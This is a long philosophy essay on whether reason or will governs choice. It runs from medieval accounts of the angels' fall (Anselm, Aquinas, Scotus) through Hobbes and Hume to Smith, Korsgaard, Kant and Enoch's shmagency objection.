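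Having two inclinations does not by itself make an agent free. A thirsty deer that smells a wolf near the water is drawn in two directions, and presumably it follows the stronger pull. On Katherin Rogers's reading of Anselm, which Timpe discusses, the desire for justice is a desire that the agent's other desires be as they ought to be. A deer has no such desire. But an intellectualist can accept Rogers's point, because assessing one's own desires is a kind of judging. Anselm and Scotus also need the claim that an agent who has made this assessment can still choose either way, and the stages in which God builds the angel don't establish it.

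### Aquinas and the rule that the angel did not consider

Aquinas wanted to explain the angels' fall without saying that they were mistaken. In the *Summa theologiae* he distinguishes choosing something bad, which always involves ignorance or error, from choosing something good in the wrong way. Someone who prays without regard to the Church's prescribed order, for example, does a good thing badly. The angels likewise sought a good thing, their ultimate happiness, but by their own power and without regard to God's rule. *How Can a Spiritual Creature Choose Evil?* (2020) describes the fault, on this view, as a lack of consideration. An angel could know the rule and still fail to consider it when choosing.

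If the angel willed not to consider the rule, that was already a bad choice, and Aquinas would need another lapse to explain it. If the angel didn't will this, the lapse merely happened to it, and it is hard to see why the angel deserves blame. *How Can a Spiritual Creature Choose Evil?* finds that Aquinas makes the lapse depend partly on the will, because the angel's will either kept the angel from considering the rule or failed to direct it to do so.

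Aquinas's *On Evil* offers a solution with the example of a carpenter who should use a ruler to cut straight. He does nothing wrong by not holding the ruler all day, but he goes wrong if he starts cutting without it. Similarly, nobody has to think about the moral rule at every moment, so not considering it is not yet a fault. Aquinas says the will's freedom is enough to explain why someone doesn't consider it. The fault begins when the agent chooses without considering the rule. This avoids a regress of bad choices, but doesn't explain why one angel consulted the rule before choosing and another did not. Aquinas's appeal to the will's freedom here brings him close to the voluntarists.

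The contemporary philosopher Scott MacDonald defends a similar account. He compares the fallen angels to a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he isn't attending to his agreement to take his children to the park. MacDonald argues that failing to attend is not an action and so needs no positive explanation. Wood replies that we expect such lapses when little is at stake, but not from an undamaged mind considering the highest good there is. He compares MacDonald's explanation to saying that a regular visitor to the Louvre tried to steal the *Mona Lisa* because he happened not to attend to the guards. Wood shows that the angels' lapse would be very surprising, but he doesn't show that it would be impossible, and MacDonald's account requires only that it be possible.

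### The masters' proposition of 1285

In 1285, when the masters of theology at Paris reconsidered the teaching of Giles of Rome, they accepted the proposition that there is no badness in the will without error or ignorance in reason. The proposition doesn't specify which defect causes the other, so both intellectualists and voluntarists can accept it, although it looked like a victory for the intellectualists, coming eight years after Tempier's condemnation. An intellectualist can hold that the error comes first and leads to the bad choice, while a voluntarist can hold that the bad will corrupts the judgement, as when a man decides to cheat his business partner and then persuades himself that no harm will come of it.

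Hoffmann finds that in voluntarist and intermediate accounts of the fall, the will becomes defective before the intellect does. He also finds that most of the medieval thinkers he studies rejected "clear-eyed evildoing", which is doing evil while fully aware that it is evil and will harm oneself. They disagreed more about whether reason goes wrong before the will in a bad choice than about whether it goes wrong at all. Hoffmann argues that all of them, including the intellectualists, at least implicitly conceded that an agent's knowledge cannot fully explain a free choice.

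### Does perfect reasoning fix what an agent values?

The answer depends on what counts as a flawless intellect. If such an intellect has true beliefs and draws the right conclusions from those it considers, Aquinas can agree with Scotus that it doesn't guarantee a good choice, because an agent may not be thinking of the relevant truth when it acts. If it also attends to everything that matters, Aquinas can say that the agent would choose well. Scotus would still disagree, since he thought a person can choose against the final judgement of her practical reason.

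Anselm's thought experiment raises a further doubt about whether reasoning supplies final ends at all. Two angels could have equally good intellects and pursue different things because God gave one only the will for happiness and the other only the will for justice. Anselm stipulates that no amount of reasoning would turn one will into the other. An intellectualist can reply that an angel that fully understood justice would come to want it, so the angel with only a will for happiness is impossible as described. The disagreement is then about whether someone can understand that a thing is good and remain unmoved by it, and Anselm assumes that this is possible.

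### The charge that the voluntarist explains nothing

When the student asks why Satan willed what he should not have, Anselm answers that it was "simply because he willed it". Rogers defends this answer. She holds that we can give Satan's reasons for each option, but that nothing earlier explains why he preferred one. She thinks this makes his choice mysterious, not contradictory. Wood accepts that Anselm has shown how the choice could be free, since Satan had a motive for each option and neither determined his choice, but thinks Anselm has not shown how it could be rational from Satan's own point of view. If a rich benefactor offered someone a fortune and she jumped out of a twenty-storey window instead of accepting it, nobody would be satisfied to hear that she was free to jump. Choosing a very nice piece of cake over the fortune would be almost as puzzling, even though she has a reason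 to want the cake.

Timpe defends voluntarism by comparing it with intellectualism. He finds that both leave some arbitrariness unresolved in their accounts of the first sin, and concludes that intellectualism has no advantage here, at least for theists. The restriction to theists matters because an intellectualist who doesn't believe that a flawless agent ever chose badly has no such choice to explain. The comparison also doesn't make Satan's choice any less arbitrary.

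Wood tries to do better with a model from economics. He puts the gift of perseverance on one axis of a graph and the forbidden good on the other. Each curve joins combinations that an angel finds equally satisfying, and a straight line marks the combinations it can obtain with a limited resource. That resource might be attention, since some goods take more of it than others. A rational angel picks the point where the line touches the highest curve it can reach. Shoppers buy more burgers when burgers become cheaper, even if their tastes stay the same, and an angel might likewise move towards the forbidden good because that good had become easier to attend to.

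The model describes how strong an angel's preferences are, whereas Anselm says only that the angel desired both goods. But God sets the original shape of the curves and cost of each good, so the explanation again leads back to God. Wood acknowledges that one can draw the graph so that a fall is extremely unlikely, which makes the fall hard to understand, or so that the angels start on the brink of falling, which makes God seem more responsible.

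## Can reasoning by itself move anyone to act?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes kept the word "will" but dropped the separate power that medieval theologians had meant by it. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651; Renascence Editions online), he describes deliberation as a succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing. The nurse wants the post when she thinks of the training, then doesn't want it when she thinks of her mother, then fears she would fail at it. Hobbes defines her will as the last appetite or aversion in the series, the one that leads directly to acting or holding back, and calls it "the act, not the faculty, of willing". Other animals also have appetites that alternate like this, so he concludes that they deliberate and have wills too.

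On this definition, only the last inclination in the series is an act of will. Hobbes argues that if the nurse's wish to accept on Tuesday made her acceptance voluntary, then by the same reasoning her reluctance on Wednesday would make it involuntary, so the same action would be both. He also counts actions done from fear as voluntary, since the last inclination can be an aversion.

The scholastics defined the will as a rational appetite. Hobbes objected that if this were so, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, because a voluntary act is one that proceeds from the will. His objection works only if "rational" means "in line with correct reasoning". Aquinas meant an appetite for whatever the intellect presents as good, and the intellect can be wrong about what is good.

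Hobbes has more trouble with decisions about the future. Suppose the nurse decides to resign at the end of the month. She hasn't acted yet, so by his definition she has only an inclination and has not yet willed anything. Most people would say that she has made up her mind, and that this is why she doesn't reopen the question every morning.

Reasoning still matters in Hobbes's account because appetites arise from foreseeing consequences, so a person who can foresee more of them deliberates better. But he also says that people call things good because they want them. If that is right, foresight moves only someone who already likes or dislikes what she foresees. David Hume later argued for this view.

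### Hume on reasoning and indifference

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never motivate an action and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. His "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger. Hume was arguing against a long tradition. Mattey's commentary on the section, which has the same title, traces the idea that reason should defeat passion back to Plato's *Republic* and the Stoics.

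Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration deals with relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other kind deals with causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only to learn what single sum will have the same effect, in paying his debt and going to market, as all the separate items together. The arithmetic affects what he does by informing him about causes and effects.

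Reasoning about causes changes what people do. When a person expects pleasure or pain from something, she feels drawn to it or repelled by it, and she comes to feel the same way about whatever she learns would cause it. But if she is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that they are connected does not move her. A nurse who didn't care about training could know which hospitals offer it and never apply. Hume concludes that the impulse does not arise from reason but "is only directed by it".

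Hume then argues that a faculty that cannot produce a volition cannot prevent one either. Only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion. If reason could supply that impulse, the same impulse would produce an action by itself when no passion was present, which Hume thinks he has just ruled out. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

This last step is sound if motives work like forces, as Hume supposes. His list of the kinds of reasoning is easier to dispute. The nurse's conclusion that she *ought* to take the post is not arithmetic, and it doesn't seem to be a prediction. A rationalist would call this a further kind of reasoning, which Hume's argument in this section excludes only by leaving it off the list. The point about indifference also concerns only knowledge of causes. It shows that such knowledge moves someone only if they have a relevant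 concern, but it doesn't show where that concern came from.

### A passion represents nothing

Hume also argues from the nature of passions. A belief can be false because it represents something and may misrepresent it. A passion, he claims, is an "original existence" that does not represent anything. Being angry, he says, no more refers to another object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Since only what represents something can conflict with the truth, he concludes that no passion can contradict reason.

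Hume allows people to call a passion unreasonable only when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve her end. In both cases the mistake is in the judgement, not in the passion. Someone might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but the longing stops once somebody convinces him that it isn't. Without a false judgement, there are no rational grounds for criticising a passion, so Hume says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. That conclusion concerns whether reason can judge final ends, as well as what moves people.

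The comparison with height is hard to accept. When the nurse is angry, she is usually angry with someone about something, for example with a manager for cancelling her leave. Modern followers of Hume mostly drop this claim and say that desires have content. The content of the nurse's desire is *that she gets the training*.

Even if passions represent nothing, reasoning could still cause them. For example, working through a proof can surprise someone. Her surprise may be unable to contradict the theorem, but the reasoning still produced it. Hume's case against reason as a source of motivation therefore depends on the argument about indifference.

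### Calm passions

Hume has to explain why people so often feel that reason is holding a desire back. He points out that reasoning usually produces little feeling, and so do some desires. His examples are benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for what is good. When these are calm, people mistake them for reason because the two feel the same. Hume defines strength of mind as calm passions prevailing over violent ones. On the train, the nurse's homesickness is violent and her ambition is calm, so she thinks her reason kept her in her seat.

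This also lets Hume reject two simpler theories. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interest, so the prospect of the greatest good does not always determine the will. They also sometimes resist a violent passion for the sake of a long-term plan, so present uneasiness does not always determine it either, though John Locke thought it generally did. When the two motives conflict, which one a person acts on depends on their character and present mood.

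Hume's explanation of the appearance also limits the evidence he can use. If calm desires feel just like judgements, a rationalist can't refute him by reporting that the nurse felt no desire, but Hume can't cite anyone's inner experience in his support either. He says that we know calm desires mainly by their effects, but a rationalist would say that the effect here, the nurse staying on the train, came from her judgement.

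Hume's view does not support voluntarism. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he defines the will as merely the impression we feel when we knowingly start a bodily movement or a new thought. For Hume, as for Hobbes, desire has the role that Henry of Ghent and Scotus gave to a separate power of choosing.

### Smith's argument from goals

Michael Smith gave the Humean theory of motivation its best-known modern defence. The theory holds that every action needs a desire which reasoning alone cannot produce. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, states it as a claim about *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain why someone acted. Each consists of a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action would bring it about. Smith separates these from *normative reasons*, the norms that govern what people should believe, want or do. His argument about motivating reasons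 runs as follows:

1. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is to be made to fit.
3. A state that the world is to be made to fit is a desire.
4. Therefore, someone who acts for a reason has a desire.

The second and third premises use the idea of *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective should correct the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's record and desires are like the shopping list.

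Smith replaces the metaphor with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, whereas a desire tends to persist and dispose her to change them. If the nurse believes that her signed letter is in her bag, but looks and finds it missing, she stops believing it. If she *wants* the letter to be in her bag and finds it missing, she goes back to the kitchen table to fetch it.

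Critics have found desires that fade and beliefs that persist when the evidence goes against them. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win as soon as it falls behind, and some people go on believing they will win the lottery after years of losing. The word "perceives" is also a problem. If perceiving that something is so includes believing it, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it only means that something appears to be so, the definition is wrong, because people go on believing that a stick is straight when it looks bent in water. Smith offered the definition as a rough one, and a Humean can try to refine it. These objections show that Smith has not yet said exactly what separates belief from desire, but they don't show that an action could occur without a desire.

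A different worry is that the argument succeeds only by stretching the word "desire". *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a doctoral thesis, discusses the philosopher G. F. Schueler's example of someone who attends a boring meeting out of duty, though in the ordinary sense she has no desire to go. A Humean can answer that she must have wanted to go in some sense, since she went voluntarily. But this broader sense covers anything that moves a person, and Donald Davidson's list of such *pro attitudes* includes moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions. If a moral view can be a pro attitude, the thesis argues, then it might motivate without any independent desire, and a rationalist can accept the Humean's answer.

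Smith's examples answer part of this. As the thesis reports, he describes John, who always buys his newspaper at a stand with mirrors and sincerely denies that he likes looking at himself. John stops preferring the stand when the mirrors are removed. In another example, a father still desires that his children do well while he is thinking of something else. Such cases show that a desire need not be a felt craving, so the woman at the meeting may have one that she isn't aware of, but they don't show that she must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether the pro attitudes are a single kind of mental state. Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, a short reply to Smith, complained that Smith's paper neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled it in the Humeans' favour.

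### Desires that come from reasoning

A rationalist can accept Smith's whole argument and still think that reasoning moves people. Thomas Nagel took this position before Smith, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He agreed that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what she does, but distinguished desires that come over a person, such as hunger, from *motivated* desires, which she reaches by deciding and deliberating. Suppose the nurse, who never thinks about old age, works out what she will need at seventy and starts paying into a pension. We can say that she now wants to provide for her old age, but perhaps we can say so only because her reasoning has moved her. Her desire would then result from her motivation, so it could not be the source of it.

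Humeans reply by looking for an earlier desire. The nurse wants to ring a letting agent because she wants a larger flat, and likewise she wants a pension because she already wanted, calmly and without noticing it, not to be poor at any age. This is convincing for the letting agent, where everyone agrees that the earlier desire exists. For the pension, the Humean needs some evidence of that desire besides the fact that she acted. *Towards a Procedural Deontology* argues that the case against motivation by belief runs into difficulty here, in tracing a motivated desire back to the earlier desire it supposedly needs. If the search ends in a desire as general as wanting to do whatever she has most reason to do, a rationalist will say that having this desire is just what it is to be rational.

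Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, think that even the step from an end to the means requires practical reason. *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* (McAninch, 2014) recounts a case of Nagel's that Korsgaard uses. Someone has been conditioned so that whenever he wants a drink and believes a pencil sharpener is in front of him, he puts a coin in it. His desire and belief together cause his action, but he has no reason for it. Korsgaard infers that a rational agent must herself recognise the connection between her belief and her desire, and that this recognition must move her.

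Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies on Hume's behalf, drawing on both Hume and Davidson. On his analysis, to desire an end is to be motivated towards it, and that motivation is mental activity aimed at bringing the end about. Someone who wants a drink is therefore already looking for ways to get one, and needs no separate faculty to transfer the motivation to the means. The man with the coin is puzzling because his action doesn't express his desire for a drink in this way. If Finlay is right, ordinary reasoning about means gives rationalists no evidence that reason can motivate. This wouldn't settle the pension case, where the two sides disagree about whether the nurse had the end in the first place.

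### States that are both belief and desire

The Humean theory also assumes that no single state is both a belief and a desire. Its opponents have proposed such states, which they call *besires*. When the nurse judges that she owes her mother a visit, a besire theorist may say that her judgment is a single state that both describes how things stand and inclines her to go.

Humeans object that a state with both directions of fit would have to do incompatible things. If someone found that the world did not match it, the state would have to disappear, as a belief does, and also persist, as a desire does. But this holds only if the state is a belief and a desire about the same thing. The nurse believes *that she owes her mother a visit*, and she is inclined to bring it about *that she visits*. Finding that she hasn't yet visited is no evidence against the belief, so the state doesn't have to both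 disappear and persist.

In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good*, Schwitzgebel (2012) doubts that there is a sharp line between belief-like and desire-like attitudes. Someone who values her privacy seems both to have beliefs about it and to want it. He thinks that believing something would be good is probably not quite the same as wanting it to happen, but that only "an unusual psychological wedge" could separate the two. If he is right, in many ordinary cases it makes little difference whether we say that a belief or a desire moved the person.

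Humeans reply that even if people rarely keep the judgement while losing the motive, a single case is enough to show that the two were always separate states.

### Keeping the judgement and losing the motive

Depression is the usual example. A man who waters his neighbour's garden whenever she is in hospital becomes depressed. He still thinks he ought to water it, and says so, but he feels no inclination to do it. The Humean says that he has kept his belief but lost a desire, and that the desire must have been what moved him before.

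People who think that moral judgement motivates by itself usually answer that it does so *other things being equal*, and that in depression other things are not equal. Bromwich, a philosopher who discusses Smith's argument, thinks this qualification makes it unclear whether the motivation belongs to the belief, because something outside the belief has to be present too.

But what the man lacks need not be a desire. A match has to be dry to light, but we wouldn't call its dryness a second thing that lit it. Similarly, freedom from depression might be a condition that judgements need in order to move people. The Humean can answer that dryness does not direct a match at anything, whereas the man has lost an inclination towards a particular action. That is a fair reply if he has stopped caring only about the garden. If he has lost the motivation to do almost anything, the absence of a general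 condition explains his inaction at least as well as the loss of a desire.

The example can also count against the Humean. The depressed man may say that he still *wants* to see his friends, and yet not ring them. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who defend a theory of action centred on desire, can accept this report. Their book *In Praise of Desire* holds that desires commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to. Smith, who defines a desire as a disposition, can say that depression blocks the disposition. But if depression can block a desire without removing it, it can do the same to a judgement that normally motivates. The example refutes the claim that a moral judgement always moves the person who makes it. It can't show whether the missing factor is a desire, because the case is invented and the answer depends partly on what clinicians find when people lose motivation.

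### The regress of deliberation

Arpaly and Schroeder have another argument, which does not depend on separating beliefs from desires. *Practical Deliberation Is Normative* describes deliberation, as they and several other philosophers do, as a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind. The nurse does it when she sits down after supper to think about the offer. The argument starts from there:

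1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity.
2. People perform voluntary activities for reasons.
3. Suppose that a person can do something for a reason only if she has deliberated about it beforehand.
4. Then before deliberating about the job, the nurse must have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that she must have deliberated about doing so, without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations.
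6. Therefore, people can do some things for reasons without having deliberated first.

Deliberation must therefore begin with processes that a person does not deliberate about or choose. Arpaly and Schroeder think that such processes are everywhere, and that people occasionally use deliberation to aid them. A nurse who catches a falling tray, or answers a patient's question in the middle of another task, acts for a reason without deliberating.

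The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *In Praise of Desire* finds something right in the argument but calls it "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are hard to establish and opponents have several defences. Opponents could deny that people always deliberate for a reason. The question about the job may come into the nurse's mind while she is washing up, and she may be halfway through an answer before she has decided to think about it. That would stop the regress, but it concedes that thinking can start without prior deliberation. Opponents must then explain why ordinary actions could not start the same way.

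A similar regress threatens Korsgaard's view, even though it does not mention deliberation. She thinks a person must recognise something as a reason and be moved by that recognition. Otherwise, the belief and desire merely operate in her, as they do in the man with the coin. But as McAninch explains, following an objection by Peter Railton, the recognition could also merely happen in her. If the nurse recognises the training as a reason only because of attitudes she has never examined, then by Korsgaard's standard she must also recognise that recognition as justified, and so on.

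Korsgaard responds that some principles are part of what acting is. Anyone who acts is at least trying to take the means to her end, just as anyone who swims is trying to propel herself through the water, however badly she does it. A person needs no further reason to follow such a principle.

McAninch replies with a dilemma about what following the principle involves. If the nurse must recognise that the principle applies and that this gives her a reason, the regress continues. Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise has the same structure. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks Achilles to add, as another premise, that the conclusion follows from them, and each added premise requires another. If the nurse can follow the principle without recognising any of this, then she can be active and rational without recognition, and it is unclear why Korsgaard demanded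 it for ordinary actions. Korsgaard says that following a principle is "embodied" in seeing certain things as reasons, and is not an extra thought. This puts Korsgaard on the second side of the dilemma, where she still has to explain why a well-functioning desire could not embody a principle equally well.

These arguments count against intellectualists who think that a person acts for a reason only if she has first reflected on it. They count much less against intellectualists who require only a judgement, because a person can judge without setting out to. The nurse may see that a patient needs help as effortlessly as she sees a table in front of her. Aquinas never made every action depend on deliberation, and a judgement that occurs to a person without deliberation could also stop the regress that threatened his account of attention. Arpaly and Schroeder think that desires get people started,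 but they need their positive theory of desire to show this, because any starting point that nobody has deliberated about would stop the regress.

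## Can reasoning set an agent's final ends, or only find the means?

Hume thought that reasoning can direct an impulse but never produce one. If he is right, the nurse can work out how to get what she wants, but her reasoning can't determine what she wants for its own sake. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected this view in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), claiming that "the will is nothing other than practical reason". If so, a person can't be governed by one rather than the other, because choosing on a principle is already a way of reasoning. From there Kant argued for a principle that he thought binds every rational being, whatever it wants.

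### From acting on a principle to the categorical imperative

Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of a law, which he calls a principle. In *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, Fix and Pendlebury give the example of a cat that gobbles up wet food when it appears in the bowl. The cat's behaviour fits a rule, but the cat doesn't act from an understanding of that rule. Suppose the nurse has promised a colleague that she will work on Saturday. She goes in because she thinks that she should keep her promises and that this is one of them. Deriving an action from a principle in this way takes reasoning. Kant calls the capacity to do this a will, so he concludes that the will is practical reason.

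Someone might object that the nurse's reason draws the conclusion and her will carries it out. Fix and Pendlebury reply that such a will would respond only to the conclusion and not to the principle about promises, so her going in would show no more understanding of that principle than the cat's eating does. If her will were sensitive to the principle, it could do everything that practical reason does, and there would be no second power. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the will merely carries out reason's conclusions, but it is less effective against Scotus, who could say that understanding a principle and committing oneself to it are two aspects of one mind.

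Kant allows that people can fail to do what they have most reason to do. A being whose will never departed from reason would have what he calls a holy will, and "ought" would not apply to it. Human beings also have inclinations that can lead them away from reason, so they experience its principles as commands, or *imperatives*.

A *hypothetical* imperative applies to a person only if she has a certain end. Kant says that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good for their purposes. He thinks that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means within her power, so far as she is rational, because willing an end, unlike wishing for it, includes thinking of oneself as bringing it about. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody knows exactly what that requires. A man who gets the wealth he wanted may find that it brings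 worry and envy, and a long life may be miserable. Rules for becoming happy are therefore advice rather than commands. Anyone can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end, so such reasoning doesn't tell people which ends to have.

A *categorical* imperative would apply to a person whatever her ends were. Kant thinks we can work out what it would require from that fact alone:

1. A categorical imperative does not depend on anything the person wants.
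2. It therefore can't tell her to act for the sake of some object of desire.
3. Once we set all such objects aside, it can require only that her *maxim*, the principle she acts on, conform to a law that holds for everyone.
4. So there is only one categorical imperative, which is to act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to become a universal law.

Kant tests this on a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing he can't. If everyone in difficulty made false promises like this, nobody would believe them, and the man couldn't get money by making one. Another man, who is comfortable, considers never helping anybody. Kant accepts that a world of such people could exist, but thinks this man can't will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

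An egoist could object to the third step. He might say that everyone ought to pursue their own advantage, which is also a law for everyone, while hoping that others don't follow it. Kant needs to show that a rational agent must be able to *will* that others act on her maxim, not merely admit that they would be justified in doing so. The bare idea of a law without conditions doesn't seem to establish that.

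The imperative so far only rules out maxims. To find an end that reason itself supplies, Kant asks what could be valuable unconditionally. The things people want have value only because people want or need them. But each person necessarily thinks of her own existence as an end in itself, and Kant holds that every other rational being does so on the same rational ground. He infers that rational nature is an end for everyone. People respect this end, rather than trying to produce more of it, by never treating anyone merely as a means and by adopting other people's ends as their own as far as they can. The inference depends on the claim that everyone's ground is the same, which Kant introduces as a postulate and promises to justify later.

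On this view, two agents who reasoned perfectly from different desires would share a final end and reject the same maxims, but some of their values would differ. One could devote her life to nursing and the other to sailing, as long as neither lied to or exploited anyone and both gave some help to others.

Kant admits this doesn't yet prove that anyone is under a categorical imperative. Examples can't prove it, because a person who seems to keep a promise out of duty may secretly fear disgrace. He therefore argues from freedom. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. If outside causes don't determine a free will, its law must be one it gives itself, and Kant identifies that law with the categorical imperative. He concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

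### If free will is practical reason, can anyone freely do wrong?

Kant's conclusion seems to imply that the man who makes a lying promise does not act freely, which would make it hard to blame him. *K.L. Reinhold's Account of Free Will in Relation to Kant's Religion within* (Walsh, 2023) describes how C. C. E. Schmid, an early defender of Kant, restricted freedom to moral action. Schmid attributed immoral actions to obstacles outside the world of experience that stopped reason from taking effect.

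Karl Leonhard Reinhold, another early Kantian, wanted to avoid this result. In 1792 he separated the will from practical reason and defined free will as the capacity to choose for or against the moral law. Kant had also insisted, in an essay published a few months earlier, that people are morally evil only through their own free deeds. In his account, an evil person adopts a supreme maxim that puts self-love before morality, and her particular choices follow from it.

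In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguished *Wille*, the will that gives the law, from *Willkür*, the power of choice that adopts maxims. A person's *Willkür* could then depart from the law that her *Wille* lays down, which seems to be what Reinhold wanted. But Kant refused to define freedom of choice as the ability to choose for or against the law. He said that only the ability to follow the law is really a capacity, and the possibility of departing from it is an incapacity. According to *Kant's Early Critics on Freedom of the Will* (2022), Reinhold replied that this rules out free immoral action and so abolishes the law's authority.

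In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), Henry Sidgwick argued that Kant used "freedom" in two senses. A person has "Good" or "Rational" freedom to the extent that she acts rationally, but she exercises "Neutral" or "Moral" freedom as much when she chooses badly as when she chooses well. Kant relies on neutral freedom to explain why a thief is responsible for a theft. The theft follows from the thief's character and circumstances, but Kant thinks his character as a whole results from a free choice outside time. But when Kant identifies the will with reason, he must mean rational freedom.

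Sidgwick thought that Kant could not treat freedom both as neutral between good and bad choices and as rationality. If freedom is neutral, a scoundrel expresses himself in his bad life as fully as a saint does in her good one, and Kant must give up the idea that people realise their true selves by obeying the moral law. If freedom is rationality, Kant loses his explanation of why wrongdoers are responsible. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good* also finds a tension, and judges that Kant's later account of evil fits the argument for freedom in his *Critique of Practical Reason* but not the one in the *Groundwork*.

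Fix and Pendlebury think Kant can explain wrongdoing without a second power. The understanding is a capacity to judge truly, and nobody proposes a separate capacity for error to explain why people often judge falsely. Wrongdoing is likewise a defective use of the one capacity to act on the moral law, which human beings are liable to misuse because they are finite. This explains how a power can go wrong by its own standard. It doesn't so easily explain why the wrongdoer deserves blame, since a tired nurse who misreads a chart also errs because she is finite. Fix and Pendlebury add that the wrongdoer, unlike someone who slips while walking, knows the good and rejects it. But explaining why the wrongdoer rejects it raises the same problem as Anselm's angel, who sinned simply because he willed to.

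Reinhold's alternative has a serious problem. If the power of choice is neutral between obeying and disobeying the moral law, a person who disobeys has not misused it, and we need a further explanation of why the law applies to her choices at all. Kant can say that reason sets an end for everyone only if acting rationally is part of what it is to have a will.

### Korsgaard's argument from what agency is

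Korsgaard defends a modern version of that claim, mainly in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks the categorical imperative and the principle of taking the means to one's ends are both part of what acting is.

In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall (1986) contrasts approaches like hers with theories that start from an aim. He illustrates the contrast with a dispute between David Gauthier and Derek Parfit. Suppose two people would both gain from keeping an agreement, but each would gain still more by breaking it. If others can tell who is likely to break agreements, a person who always maximises her own benefit will find few partners, and will do worse than someone disposed to keep her word. Gauthier concludes that keeping the agreement is rational, because a fully rational person would be disposed to keep it. Parfit replies that acquiring a disposition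 can be rational even if some of the acts it leads to are not. He starts from an aim, such as making one's own life go as well as possible, and uses it to assess dispositions and acts separately. Darwall connects Gauthier's argument with the Kantian approach, in which one starts from an ideal of the rational person and asks what she would do.

Korsgaard starts from what makes a movement a person's own action. We can set out the main argument in steps:

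1. An action is something that a person does, not just something that happens because of a desire in her.
2. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs some principle for deciding.
3. If her principle applied only to this desire on this occasion, nothing would distinguish her decision from the desire's simply winning.
4. She must therefore act on a principle that she also takes to apply in other relevantly similar cases.
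5. Acting on such a principle is what the categorical imperative requires, so anyone who acts is committed to it.

Korsgaard can also explain bad actions. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, because a house is meant partly to provide shelter. Similarly, a bad action is still an action, but it does a poor job of unifying the person as its author, which is what every action is meant to do.

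The third step is plausible for a person who changes her principle whenever her desires change. But a thief who always takes what he wants when nobody is looking has a principle that covers other cases. Korsgaard recognises this and distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires only that a person act on some law, from the moral law, which covers all rational beings. To get from the categorical imperative to the moral law, she argues that people act for reasons that come from their *practical identities*, such as being a mother or a nurse. On her view, they need such identities because they are human beings who must have reasons to act, so in valuing any identity they are committed to valuing their own humanity. She then argues that reasons are essentially shareable, so people must also value humanity in others.

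The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his desires, sometimes resists them for the sake of the code, and would despise himself if he broke it. Korsgaard replied that the code does give him obligations, but that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he should give up the role. This reply depends heavily on reasons being shareable. The Mafioso can value his own capacity to live by a code and regard his rival's capacity as the rival's concern, and it isn't obvious that he has made an error in reasoning.

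If Korsgaard's whole argument succeeds, two perfect reasoners will both value humanity, although one may be a nurse and the other a sailor. If only the first five steps succeed, both will act on principles that they apply consistently, but they might have no final end in common.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), raised an objection that would apply even if every step worked. Suppose that an agent must aim to unify herself by acting on universal principles. Someone could reply that she doesn't mind whether she counts as an agent, and would be happy to be a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without this aim. Enoch compares agency with chess. A person who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent may not really be playing chess, but this gives her a reason to try only if she has a reason to play. Similarly, he argues, we need an independent reason to be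 agents before the standards of agency can give us reasons to act.

Luca Ferrero replied in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency has a wider scope than any other pursuit, because a person engages in all of them by exercising it. And while a chess player can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, a person who considers whether to give up agency is already exercising it, because she is weighing reasons and trying to reach a decision. She can end her agency, for example by killing herself, but if she decides to do so for reasons, she acts as an agent up to that point.

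Enoch replied in a later paper that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may still wonder why he should care about checkmate. Ferrero's disanalogy still has some force, because the prisoner can question chess by standards outside chess, whereas someone who asks for a reason to be an agent already accepts some standards for what counts as a reason, so she can't consistently reject them all.

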